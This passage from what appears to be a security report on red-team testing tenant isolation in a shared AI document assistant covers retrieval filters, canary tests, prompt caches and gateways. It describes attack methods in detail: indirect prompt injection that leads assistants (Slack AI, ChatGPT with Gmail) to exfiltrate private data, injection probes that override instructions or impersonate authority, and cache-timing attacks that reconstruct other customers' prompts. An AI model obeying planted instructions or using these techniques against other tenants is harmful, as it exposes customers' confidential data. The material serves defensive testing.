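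Neither requirement is likely to apply to the document assistant. The standard is about payment card security, and most contracts and memos contain no card numbers. Even if some did, the PCI Security Standards Council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1* limits the term "multi-tenant service provider". The term covers services whose customers manage their own environment or have administrative control over their own part of it, but not a single common platform where customers see only their own data and the provider manages all access and infrastructure.

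The assistant looks more like the second kind, although the case is less clear when a law firm administrator controls her colleagues' permissions. The exclusion is a little odd from the customers' point of view. A shared platform may depend entirely on one search filter to keep its customers apart, so testing that filter regularly would seem more important.

### Language models, caches and retrieval

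None of these FedRAMP and PCI DSS rules mentions language models, prompt caches or retrieval. The word "caching" appears in FedRAMP's 2026 assessment rules only in the name of a control for the system that looks up internet addresses.

The rules are general enough to cover AI features. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance requires a test of all aspects of the service, which clearly include an assistant that searches files. But testers can meet the wording without considering the model. They might check the login, try the download page and confirm that sessions expire, all from two proper production tenants, and never ask the assistant a question. A provider that wants more thorough testing should write the matrix of components and goals into the contract with its testers.

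### Testing in production or in a copy

FedRAMP's 2022 guidance requires testing on the live system, except that a development copy may supply the second tenant if the independent testers confirm that the attacks are still properly tested. Under the guidance, a production system should be robust enough to survive a penetration test, but a provider that fears serious harm can ask to leave out a particular attack. PCI DSS suggests using mock-up customers but doesn't specify whether they should be on the live system.

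There are strong reasons to test isolation in production, because many leaks come from settings rather than the program itself. A test copy of the document assistant might have the correct search filter while one live server still runs last month's version. The copy might also have a nearly empty cache and only two customers, which would probably hide a fault that appears when hundreds of companies send requests at once.

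Testing in production is risky because real customers use the same servers. A successful attack could return a real law firm's file instead of the test memo, and an attempt to exhaust the servers could cut off every customer. In 2026, AI models under test broke into real companies, so a provider also has reason to be careful about running an automated attacker in production.

A copy of the service lets the team run tests that would be irresponsible on the live system, which holds customers' files. The team can overload the copy, delete files and record every prompt in full. It can also switch off the search filter and run the canary test. If no canary then appears in the contractor's account, the test itself is faulty, and a clean result from production would be little evidence of isolation.

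The 2026 vulnerability rules are another reason to keep a copy of the system for testing. They advise providers against weakening security to make testing easier, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 instruction to let testers past firewalls and other blocking devices. On the copy, the provider can lower those defences without exposing anyone.

For the document assistant, it would make sense to try every attack in the copy first, with the filter both on and off. The team could then repeat the "read" and "change" attacks in production, aimed only at the two test tenants, and stop if a real customer's data appears. It would run the "disturb" attacks only in the copy, except for small ones that measure whether a burst of requests from the contractor noticeably slows the lawyers' answers. An engineer should also compare the settings of the two systems on the day of the test, because results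 from the copy may not hold in production where the settings differ.

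## Can retrieval, memory and tools carry one customer's data to another?

Retrieval, memory and tools can each carry one customer's data to another if they handle a request without checking which tenant sent it. Suppose the contractor's site manager asks the document assistant why work on the north stairwell is late. The service identifies his company from his login and attaches the contractor's tenant label to his request. It then loads his earlier messages, checks whether it has already answered a similar question, searches the document store and perhaps calls a connected tool, such as a calendar. The model writes an answer from what these steps collect.

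Each step reads from a store that may also hold the law firm's data. Each step therefore needs its own check, because even when data is labelled correctly, the next piece of software may ignore the label.

### Document search

A search engine ranks passages by how well they match a question, which has nothing to do with who may read them. The best match for the site manager's question could well be the law firm's strategy memo, because the memo discusses the delay in detail. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the "relevance-authorization gap". They define a secure search as one that returns only these documents:

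{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the shared collection, d is a document in it, q is the question, u is the user, and θ is the lowest relevance score the search accepts. P is the access policy, which determines which documents each user can access. A search with no filter applies only the first condition.

The team should run the canary test on every kind of search the service offers, because neither keyword search nor search by meaning enforces permissions by itself. An engineer may have added the permission filter to only one of them.

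The policy also has to distinguish between users within a company, which a cross-tenant test doesn't check. From 21 January 2026, a bug let Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarise emails that companies had labelled confidential, despite rules meant to keep it away from them. Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* quotes Microsoft as saying that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The emails were in the user's own Drafts and Sent Items folders. A test with two customers would have missed the bug, because the data never left its tenant.

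### Why the filter must come before the model

If the model is only instructed never to reveal another company's files, the memo is still in its input, and a reworded question might get the model to reveal it. A filter compares the label on the request with the label on the passage, so rewording the question makes no difference.

Arceo and Narsing therefore assume that the model may leak anything it receives, and their design removes unauthorised passages before assembling the input.

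Filtering retrieved text by the user's access permissions can't stop every attack that uses that text. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, describes a flaw that PromptArmor, a security company, found in the AI search feature of Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker could plant text in a public channel that made the assistant show another user a link. If the user clicked it, the link sent private data to the attacker's server. That user had permission to read both the public channel and the private data, so an access filter would have let both through.

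The contractor's letter would work the same way. The law firm is allowed to read a letter in its own files, so the filter will correctly let the assistant retrieve it for a lawyer. To stop the letter from causing the assistant to leak the memo, the provider also has to restrict where the assistant can send data and which links it can display.

The timing of the filter also matters. Some databases can apply it during the search, while others return the best matches first and leave the service to discard other tenants' passages. Arceo and Narsing tested filtering after the search on collections of different sizes, fetching five times as many passages as they needed. The filter never let another tenant's passage through. But the share of relevant passages that reached the top five results fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 10% in one of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000, because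 other tenants' passages had taken up the places in the initial results.

This could mislead a red team, since a search that finds almost nothing for anyone will also leak almost nothing. The contractor could also exploit it by uploading thousands of files about the stairwell, which would crowd out the law firm's passages before the filter ran. The lawyers would stop getting useful answers even though no data had leaked. Arceo and Narsing did not try this attack, but they recommend databases that filter during the search, which should prevent it.

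### An experiment with the filter on and off

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested their design in OGX, an open-source framework for building AI services. They created three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in subject. They compared four configurations, with the search filter on or off and with either the customer's software or the provider's server controlling the sequence of searches and calls to the model.

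Each configuration received 300 authorised queries, 300 cross-tenant probes and 90 prompt-injection probes. In a typical cross-tenant probe, a finance user asked for engineering documents. The injection probes were attempts to override instructions, impersonate someone with more authority, exploit debugging functions or manipulate the context. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one passage the user was not allowed to see.

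| Who controls the steps | Search filter | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's software | Off | 100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) |
| Customer's software | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Provider's server | Off | At least 98% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) |
| Provider's server | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |

With the filter off, plain questions leaked data more often than injection attempts did. The injection attempts that succeeded worked through ordinary relevance ranking, and their extra wording may have made them a worse match for the documents. A team that spent its two weeks on clever prompts could therefore underestimate how easily an unfiltered search leaks data.

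The 0% in the second row depends on the customer's software behaving as intended. A contractor who controlled that software could skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one, if the provider had left one accessible. Testers should therefore send requests directly to the search service. Moving control to the server prevents this bypass, but in the experiment it added about three seconds to each answer and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load. The filter itself, including the login check, added only about 19 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to omit it.

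Leak rates measured with the filter off are a weaker guide to real services than they seem. In a separate benchmark, which used artificial data built to look about 95% similar across tenants, an unfiltered search leaked on 52% of queries. Neither system had any protection, so the difference in leak rates must come from the data and the questions.

The 0% results are also close to what the design guarantees in theory. The guarantee assumes that the login always identifies the right tenant, that every document gets the correct owner at upload and keeps it, and that the database applies its filters correctly. In the experiment, a mock login service supplied the identities. The assumptions rule out many of the faults that a red team would look for in the document assistant, such as scanned text with no tenant label. The experiment supports the claim that a working filter stops leaks through search,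 but it doesn't show whether a given provider's filter works.

Arceo and Narsing also exclude compromised servers, insiders, attacks that exploit timing or caches, and anything the model learned in training. Their injection probes came from a malicious tenant's own queries, so the results don't cover an instruction planted in a document that the victim later retrieves.

### Stored conversations

The assistant saves conversations so that a lawyer can ask a follow-up question the next day. When she does, her browser typically sends the number of the earlier conversation, and the server loads it. If the server doesn't check who owns that conversation, the contractor can send the same number and continue the lawyer's conversation, which includes the passages retrieved for her. A tester tries this with conversation numbers from the other test account.

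A less obvious fault is checking permissions only at the start of a conversation. A consultant might work for both companies and switch between them under one login. If the service keeps the same conversation open, passages from the law firm will still be in the model's input when he asks a question for the contractor. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking access again at every turn. To test this, the tester can switch companies or remove a user's access halfway through a conversation, then ask about something retrieved earlier.

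The same applies to anything the service derives from a conversation. OGX can summarise a long conversation to save space, and some assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. A summary of a privileged discussion needs the same tenant label as the discussion, and a tester should look for canaries in both.

Conversations can also leak without involving the assistant. In early August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 144,000 chat logs in a storage area belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the area had no password, and the company locked it about a month later. A tester could have questioned the chatbot from two accounts for weeks without discovering this, because finding it required looking for the storage from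 outside, without logging in.

In another case, a supplier held the logs. The workplace software company Notion used Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, to classify chats for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that Fireworks reported a breach on 2 November, which at first seemed to involve only synthetic test data. Six days later, Fireworks confirmed the full dataset involved, and Notion found customers' chat transcripts in it. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. The attackers got into Fireworks' development system through its cloud provider, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*.

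A two-tenant test of Notion would not have reached Fireworks' systems. The document assistant's provider can still reduce this risk by tracing a test conversation to every company that receives a copy and asking what each keeps and for how long.

### Deleting conversations after use

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes deleting each session's documents and messages when the session ends, so that the service no longer has them to leak. The proposal also strictly separates tenants by giving each one its own running copy of the model and its own document store.

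Zhang and colleagues tested cross-tenant leakage using three departments of an invented organisation. Human resources held salary records, finance held budget plans, and research and development held notes on algorithms. Users in one department asked for another's secrets, for example by requesting a summary of the finance department's internal budget. No prompt succeeded, but the researchers do not say how many they tried. They acknowledge that the experiment covers only "prompt-based and semantic leakage", which leaves out attacks on the systems around the model.

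An appendix covers some of those attacks. Thirty-five attempts to guess or exploit database credentials compromised two tenants' databases. In a test of shared logs, 2 of the 20 entries a tenant could see were leaks. Zhang and colleagues combine these results into a defence success rate of 92%.

The appendix excludes attacks through prompts from that figure. The paper also defines its credential measure as the share of databases compromised but divides by the number of attempts. If the attacks targeted the same three departments, two compromised databases would be most of the databases targeted, and 6% would be misleadingly low.

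Unlike the document assistant, each department's model had access only to its own store, so a prompt could not retrieve another department's data. The clean result is therefore weak evidence about a service in which one search filter separates the law firm's data from the contractor's. The log leaks are more relevant, because many services send every customer's activity to the same logs even when they separate everything else.

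Deleted files remained on the user's device in 3 of 30 runs that involved a crash or similar interruption, and on the server in 4 of 30 runs with problems such as a lost connection. A tester could check for this failure in the document assistant by cutting the connection just after a lawyer deletes a conversation, then seeing whether anyone can still retrieve it.

### Reused answers and other cached data

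Many employees ask nearly the same question, so a provider may save money by storing finished answers. When a new question is similar enough to an old one, the service returns the old answer without searching or calling the model. This store is separate from the prompt cache.

If the service reuses stored answers to similar questions across all its customers, it can give one customer an answer based on another's data. Suppose a lawyer asks what the firm would accept to settle the stairwell dispute and gets an answer based on the memo. The site manager then asks what the law firm would accept and receives the same answer. Even a perfect search filter wouldn't prevent this, because the service returns the stored answer without running the filter. The contractor could also fill the store with false answers for the lawyers to receive.

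The order of the probes is crucial. The tester first asks, as a lawyer, a question whose answer contains a canary, then asks the same question as the contractor, and then rephrases it. An answer that arrives unusually fast, in exactly the lawyer's wording, is a strong clue that the system reused a stored answer. If the team runs all the contractor's probes before anyone has used the law firm's account, the store will be empty and the test will miss the fault. Even within one company, an answer based on a partner's private file shouldn't go to a trainee who can't open that file.

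A fault involving a different kind of cache caused one of the best-known leaks between users of an AI service. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the problem to an open-source program that connected ChatGPT's servers to a cache of user information. The servers shared a pool of connections to this cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it.

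Usually the mismatch caused an error, but sometimes the leftover reply was of the type the server expected, and the server accepted it as valid. A change at 1 a.m. Pacific time had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. The bug may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

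Users noticed the leak and posted screenshots on Reddit and Twitter, according to 21CTO's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT Users’ Data*. An ordinary two-tenant test would probably have missed the bug, since a tester who asks one question at a time rarely cancels a request. Sending many simultaneous requests from both accounts and cancelling them frequently would have given the test a better chance of finding it. OpenAI later added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The document assistant needs the same check on its replies.

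### Connected tools

A connected tool lets the assistant do things like read a calendar or look up a task in a project management system. As with document search, the main danger is that the tool may run with the assistant's permissions instead of the user's. A shared file service would then handle the site manager's request as if it were an authorised request from the assistant.

Many of these connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in late 2024. The model asks for a tool, and the application around the model decides whether to pass the request on. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) says this application should apply access policy. It also warns that tools with overly broad permissions can put sensitive data in the model's input or its logs.

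For each tool, the tester requests an item that belongs to the other company, once through the assistant and once by calling the tool directly. She also checks which account is named in the tool's access log. If every request comes from the assistant's account, the tool can't distinguish the two companies' requests, and any separation depends on other software.

In 2025, a bug at Asana, which sells project management software, could have shown users data from other organisations. The bug was in an MCP server that Asana released on 1 May so that AI assistants could read and update customers' projects. Asana's *MCP Server* described it as an experimental beta tool, and customers had to opt in. Asana discovered the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug seems to have been there since the release.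 The data may have included project details, discussions and uploaded files, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

Asana said the incident did not result from a hack, and UpGuard found no sign that anyone had viewed the exposed data. Asana still asked customers to delete any data they had obtained that wasn't theirs. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) records that Asana called the interruption "maintenance" on its public status page on 5 June and first mentioned a bug there on 16 June, the day it notified customers. The server came back the next day, and SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) notes that customers had to reconnect to it manually.

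Asana found this bug itself, after 34 days. A two-tenant test before release may well have caught it sooner, since the bug apparently let one organisation's users receive another's data through the normal interface. In its notice, Asana blamed a bug in its code but didn't describe the faulty check, so it's hard to be more definite. If the leak was intermittent, testers would have needed to repeat the test many times.

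More recently, the security company Check Point used two accounts to find a less direct route in ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a closed-off space for one account's work. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, containers could not contact each other but could all reach the same internal service for installing software. A container could attach notes to an item in that service, and containers from other accounts could read them.

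Check Point's researchers used this in an attack. They left instructions in the shared service, and a prompt or shared conversation in the victim's account directed ChatGPT to them. In a demonstration, ChatGPT then retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker's session could collect it. The victim saw only an ordinary reply. OpenAI has since closed this route.

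The researchers caught this flaw with a two-tenant test only because they looked behind the tool for something the two accounts shared. They would probably have found nothing by asking each account for the other's emails. The equivalent test for the document assistant is to write a canary from one test account into every temporary file, package store or queue that a tool can reach, then try to read it from the other account.

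### Models trained on customer files

If the provider later trained its model on customers' files, the search filter would no longer be enough to keep one customer's data from another. Training changes the numerical values inside the model, and some of the law firm's text could become recoverable from those values. The model might then repeat part of the memo to the contractor even though the service had retrieved nothing. Deleting the memo from the document store wouldn't remove it from the model.

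Arceo and Narsing acknowledge that their design protects data that enters the model's input, but not data the model has learned. A separate model for each customer would solve this, but they consider it too expensive at scale. Jayaraman and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which adds small trained components to a shared model and activates them according to the user's permissions. Zhang and colleagues object that this method doesn't structurally separate customers. A service using it would also have to activate the right component for each request, so testers would have to check that choice as carefully as they check the search filter.

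To test a model trained on customer files, the team has to plant canaries in the law firm's files before training starts. Afterwards, a tester logs in as the contractor, switches off document search, and gives the model the beginning of a planted sentence to see whether it supplies the rest. With search on, she couldn't tell whether a canary came from the model or the document store. A model is less likely to memorise a sentence it has seen only once, so the team should plant some canaries once and others many times.

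The provider should also check for easily overlooked ways that customers' data can enter training. The software that ranks search results may learn from employees' questions, and rating an answer may add the whole conversation to the training data for the next version of the model. The team can plant a canary in a rated conversation and ask an engineer to search the training data for it before the next training run.

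## Can shared servers and caches expose one customer to another?

The law firm's and the contractor's prompts still run on the same servers, even if the document assistant retrieves only the right company's files and nobody has trained the model on them. Those servers reuse work from earlier prompts to save time. They may also store conversations and keep records of which machines are failing. Researchers have shown, mostly on their own test systems, that these practices can leak information between customers or let one customer cut off another.

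### How a fast answer gives away a prompt

Before a language model writes anything, the server has to process the whole prompt. It splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, it computes intermediate results that depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same opening therefore have the same results for that opening. If the server has kept those results in its prompt cache, it can start processing where the prompts differ, and the first word of the answer arrives sooner.

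Caching noticeably shortens the wait for the first word of a response. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the difference on one NVIDIA A100 chip. When prompts shared their first 2,119 tokens, the first word took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. When they shared their first 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds.

To find matches, the server divides each prompt into blocks and computes a key for each block. The blocks are 16 tokens long in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The keys form a chain:

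h₀ = H(block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Each key depends on the previous one, so a match has to begin at the first token. Two long prompts that first differ at token 1,990 still match on about 124 blocks, but they would match on none if they differed at token 5.

The flaw is that these formulas don't include the customer's identity. Suppose the assistant has a form for settlement offers. The service turns it into a prompt that starts with the provider's standing instructions, then gives the amount, then several pages of standard terms. The contractor's staff have the same form, so they know every word except the amount. The site manager could enter £400,000 and time the reply. If someone has recently sent the same figure, the server can skip processing the standard terms as well as the instructions, and he gets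 his answer noticeably faster. He gets only one reliable test of each figure, because his own request puts it in the cache.

Guessing free text is much harder. If a model has a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, as some might, an attacker who knows nothing about a 16-token block faces 152,000¹⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁸³. An eight-digit account number in a form the attacker already knows has only 10⁸ possibilities, and an attacker who suspects a particular number can check it with one request. Addagada therefore warns that larger blocks protect ordinary conversation but do little for forms, which often hold the most sensitive data.

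### "I Know What You Asked"

The best-known attack of this kind is PromptPeek, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented in "I Know What You Asked" at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. The attacker is an ordinary customer of a shared server who tries to rebuild another customer's prompt one token at a time. According to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), the paper describes "sending dummy and candidate requests and observing the return order".

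Some servers first handle whichever waiting request has the longest match in the cache, so an attacker can use the order of responses to work out another customer's prompt one token at a time. The attacker sends a guess among dummy requests that match nothing. If the guess comes back ahead of dummies sent earlier, it was right, and the attacker moves on to the next token. This method doesn't require measuring small differences in time.

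The attack needs a cache that customers share, a server that handles requests in this order, and enough dummy requests to exceed what the server can process at once. The main serving programs don't meet the second condition by default. Sun and Xiao checked their code and documentation and found that they all take requests in order of arrival unless configured otherwise.

How often the attack works is less clear. Addagada gives a success rate of 99–100% on SGLang, another serving program, but describes an attacker who compares response times to pick the victim's prompt from a known list. This doesn't match the method Sun and Xiao quote, and picking from a list is much easier than rebuilding an unknown prompt. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a stranger could recover from the law firm's conversations.

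Addagada's figures for another attack, InputSnatch, seem more relevant to the settlement form because InputSnatch fills in the unknown fields of a known template. Under realistic limits on time and requests, it recovered 62% of disease names and 13.5% of symptom descriptions.

### Which services shared their caches

Laboratory attacks don't reveal whether commercial services share their caches between customers. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 of them from the outside. They used two accounts, one as victim and one as attacker, and compared two sets of response times:

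- **Possible hits:** the victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, repeating it if necessary. The attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending.
- **Certain misses:** an account sent a fresh random prompt that nobody could have sent before.

They collected 250 times for each set, in random order, and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of replies that had arrived by time t. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two sets at any time:

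D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Without a shared cache, both sets contain only misses, so the gap should be small. The researchers reported caching only if the chance of seeing such a large gap without it was at most 1 in 100 million.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports tests of 17 providers in up to three stages. The researchers first put the attacker and victim in the same account, then in two accounts in one organisation, and finally in two different organisations. They moved to the next stage only if they had found caching in the one before. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers.

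| Provider | Model | Widest sharing found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All customers |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All customers |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All customers |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All customers |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B Instruct | All customers |
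| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation |

At OpenAI and Azure, the model with the shared cache was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a computer can search by meaning. The document assistant could face the same risk, because a provider might send every uploaded file through such a model to build its search index. The cached text would then be the customers' documents.

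The audit showed that the caches were shared, which falls well short of reading anyone's prompts. A single response time measured over the internet was also an unreliable sign of a cache hit. When the researchers timed the replies themselves, their ability to tell hits from misses scored between 0.71 and 0.90, on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. At Replicate, they could use times that the service reported, and the score was 1.00.

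Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, including ending cache sharing between organisations and correcting their documentation. Sun and Xiao report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks now limit each cache to an organisation, workspace or account.

These limits may not separate the law firm from the contractor, because a company that rents out a model treats the assistant's provider as one account. Both customers' prompts may then end up in the same cache. Sun and Xiao report that they and other researchers have seen this with relays, which are companies that resell access to models and merge their clients' identities.

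The provider can run the same audit between its two test tenants. It should keep the first stage, with both roles in one account, to confirm that the test can detect a cache. It also has to confirm that requests meant to miss the cache did miss it. Addagada checked this by reading the server's own counters and accepting a run only if the cache had supplied less than 5% of the supposedly uncached text.

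### Separate caches and what they cost

The most dependable repair is to include the customer's identity in the keys. The service computes a secret value for each tenant, called a salt, and adds it to the first block:

h₀ = H(salt, block 0)

Because the keys form a chain, every later key changes too, so the contractor's guess can no longer match the law firm's entry, even if the text is identical. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request.

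Computing the salt takes about a microsecond, so the main drawback is the loss of shared work. Every tenant needs its own copy of the results for the standing instructions, although these are the same for everyone. On Addagada's measurements, an employee would wait about 117 milliseconds longer for the first answer after her company's cache had emptied, assuming instructions of about 2,000 tokens. Later questions would be fast again. This delay seems minor for a law firm that uses the assistant all day. The provider might be affected more, since a thousand small customers who each ask one question an hour would make the server repeat a lot of work.

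Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the customer's own material begins, so that all tenants share results only for the standing instructions. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the estimated wait is 41.2 milliseconds, and the method keeps about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, it keeps about 63%. Nobody has measured this on a working system, and vLLM's current option salts the whole prompt. The provider would also have to find the right boundary for every kind of prompt, which in the settlement form would have to fall before the amount.

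Emptying the cache at the end of each session helps less. In Addagada's simulation, one attack still succeeded 19.5% of the time and another 9.8%, because an attacker could probe during the session. With salting, the simulated success rate was 0%, but Addagada points out that this follows from the design of the keys and isn't an experimental finding.

### Why hiding the fast answers doesn't work

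Several researchers have looked for a way to keep a shared cache while hiding when a request matches it. The server could delay a fast answer until it looks slow, or add a random delay to every answer, but Sun and Xiao found a way to get around both defenses.

In each step, a serving program processes waiting requests in order until it reaches a fixed number of tokens, 2,048 in the main tests. A request that matches the cache takes less work, so the requests queued behind it move forward. With a match of 1,024 tokens, all 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

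To exploit this, the attacker sends a guess with a group of his own short requests before and after it. He ignores the reply to the guess and checks at which step the short requests finish. If they finish a step early, the guess was in the cache.

Sun and Xiao measure an attack's success by its "advantage", which is how often the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus how often the attacker gives that answer when it isn't. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. They replayed recorded traffic from a real service on one server at up to half its capacity. A single guess gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

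Delaying only the fast answer doesn't affect this attack, since the attacker never uses that answer. Random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the size Addagada tested, still left the attacker an advantage above 0.98 under load. Reducing it to 0.1 on an idle server took an average delay 9 to 16 times the time saving the attacker was trying to detect. For the 1,024-token match, that means adding an average of at least 0.6 seconds to every answer to hide a saving of less than 0.07 seconds. A provider would do better to switch off the shared cache.

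They also prove a general limit. Suppose a defence lets an attacker gain an advantage of at most ε. Let R be the range of whatever benefit a customer gets, such as seconds of waiting time up to some maximum. Then the average benefit that the customer can draw from a text that k other accounts have sent is limited:

benefit ≤ R × k × ε

If waiting times can't exceed one second, five other accounts have sent the text, and ε is 0.01, sharing saves the customer at most 0.05 seconds on average. If ε is 0, the customer saves nothing, because a customer who gets noticeably faster answers thanks to someone else's prompt can also detect that prompt. The proof covers customers who stay within ordinary rate limits. In principle, a provider could still save computing power by reusing earlier work and holding each answer until it would have been ready without sharing.

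The attacker's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98 at three-quarters of the server's capacity, mostly because the server had already discarded the victim's text to make room. When four servers took requests in turn, a single guess gave an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11 for a 1,024-token text, because the guess often reached the wrong server.

A positive result can also mislead if most guesses are wrong. Sun and Xiao estimate that a positive result might be right as little as 14% of the time if only one guess in 1,000 is in the cache. The contractor would get much more reliable results by testing a short list of likely settlement figures than by testing every possible amount.

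Sun and Xiao tried one case that resembles the document assistant. A victim asked questions of a standard retrieval system that searched 48 Wikipedia articles, and an attacker tried to tell which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time on a server at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. It helped considerably that the attacker knew when the victim asked. Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, where the success rates could be quite different.

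A provider that delayed its fast answers could pass an audit like Gu and colleagues', which times only the reply to the guess, and still leak through the requests behind it, so testers should time those requests too. Sun and Xiao recommend that providers who need isolation salt the cache for each group that must be kept apart, using a label from whichever software identifies the groups. In the document assistant, the provider's own software identifies the tenant and would have to pass a salt to the model server with every request.

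### Two customers in one server process

The model server may also store whole conversations. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama tested this in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) using llama.cpp, an open-source program that many people use to run models on their own computers. The program can also serve several clients at once, and an optional feature saves a conversation's state so the server can resume it later.

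The researchers gave two clients different valid access keys to one server. The first client saved a conversation containing a canary. The second then asked the server to restore that conversation, and the server did so in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models. The server required a valid key but didn't check whether the key's holder owned the conversation.

When the second client asked the model to continue, the canary appeared in the answer in 126 of the 200 trials. The rate depended heavily on the model:

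| Model | Conversation restored | Canary appeared in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

A team that tested with Phi-4 and judged isolation by the model's answers could easily have missed the flaw. If the flaw shows up in the answers in one trial out of 50 on average, a team running ten trials would miss it about 82% of the time.

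The fix is to check who owns a conversation before restoring it. Providers that never turn the feature on aren't exposed to this flaw. Ibrahim and colleagues attacked only their own servers and reported the flaws they found to the programs' maintainers. The flaw also shows why the placement of access checks matters. The document assistant might verify the owner of every conversation in its own software, then pass only a conversation number to a model server that verifies nothing. Anyone who could reach that server directly would bypass the first check.

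The same server also leaked information through its prompt cache. With Qwen, the first word arrived after an average of 47 milliseconds for cached text and 1,150 for uncached text. Cached and uncached times didn't overlap for any of the four models, even over an ordinary internet connection. The gap was much wider than on Addagada's A100, probably because the researchers used a modest computer.

### What remains in memory, and who could reach it

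A server can also keep unintended copies of a prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues had 12 test customers use one llama.cpp process in turn, then searched its memory. They found 110 copies of prompts from 11 of the 12 customers.

In ordinary processing, the program copies a prompt's text when it reads the request, when it fits the text into the model's template, and when it needs more space. It then marks the old memory as free without overwriting it. The researchers changed the program to erase some of these copies, which removed 69% of the leftover text. But prompts from the same number of customers remained, because each had other copies that the change didn't cover. Erasing the prompt cache changed the response time by less than 0.6%, so speed isn't a good reason to leave it unerased. Running part of the model on a graphics chip didn't help, because the program still prepared the prompts in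 main memory.

An ordinary customer can't read this memory. The researchers assumed an attacker whose program was already running under the same user account as the server. In the document assistant, that might be someone who had taken over another program on the machine or broken out of a container. How much such an attacker could steal depends partly on how long the model server has been running and how many customers it has served. Even a careful search filter would then do very little to protect those customers from each other's data being exposed.

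Even if the provider isn't allowed to test the container itself, as on AWS, it can test what an escape would expose. An engineer can run canaries through both test accounts on a private copy of the system, then save the server's memory and search it for them. If old canaries turn up, the provider could give customers with sensitive data their own server process or restart shared processes more often. The researchers found no canaries in the memory areas they examined after the process had ended, but they didn't check whether the computer had physically erased them.

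### One customer's errors, another customer's outage

Tenant isolation also means that one customer can't disturb another's service. Separate request limits are the usual protection, but *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how one customer can block another using only requests that the limits allow through.

The researchers studied LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that receives requests from many applications and chooses a model server for each one. If a server fails, LiteLLM stops using it for five seconds by default. This "cooldown" applies to all customers, which makes sense when the server is broken. But the researchers found two ways to trigger it when the server could still have served other customers.

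One attack uses requests that the gateway rejects. The attacker first uses up his own allowance, then sends another request that names a server in its attached data. The gateway refuses this request without contacting the server, because the attacker is over his limit, but records the refusal as a failure of that server. With two main servers, two rejected requests were enough to send the victim to a backup. The attacker has to know the servers' internal names, but the gateway can reveal one in its replies.

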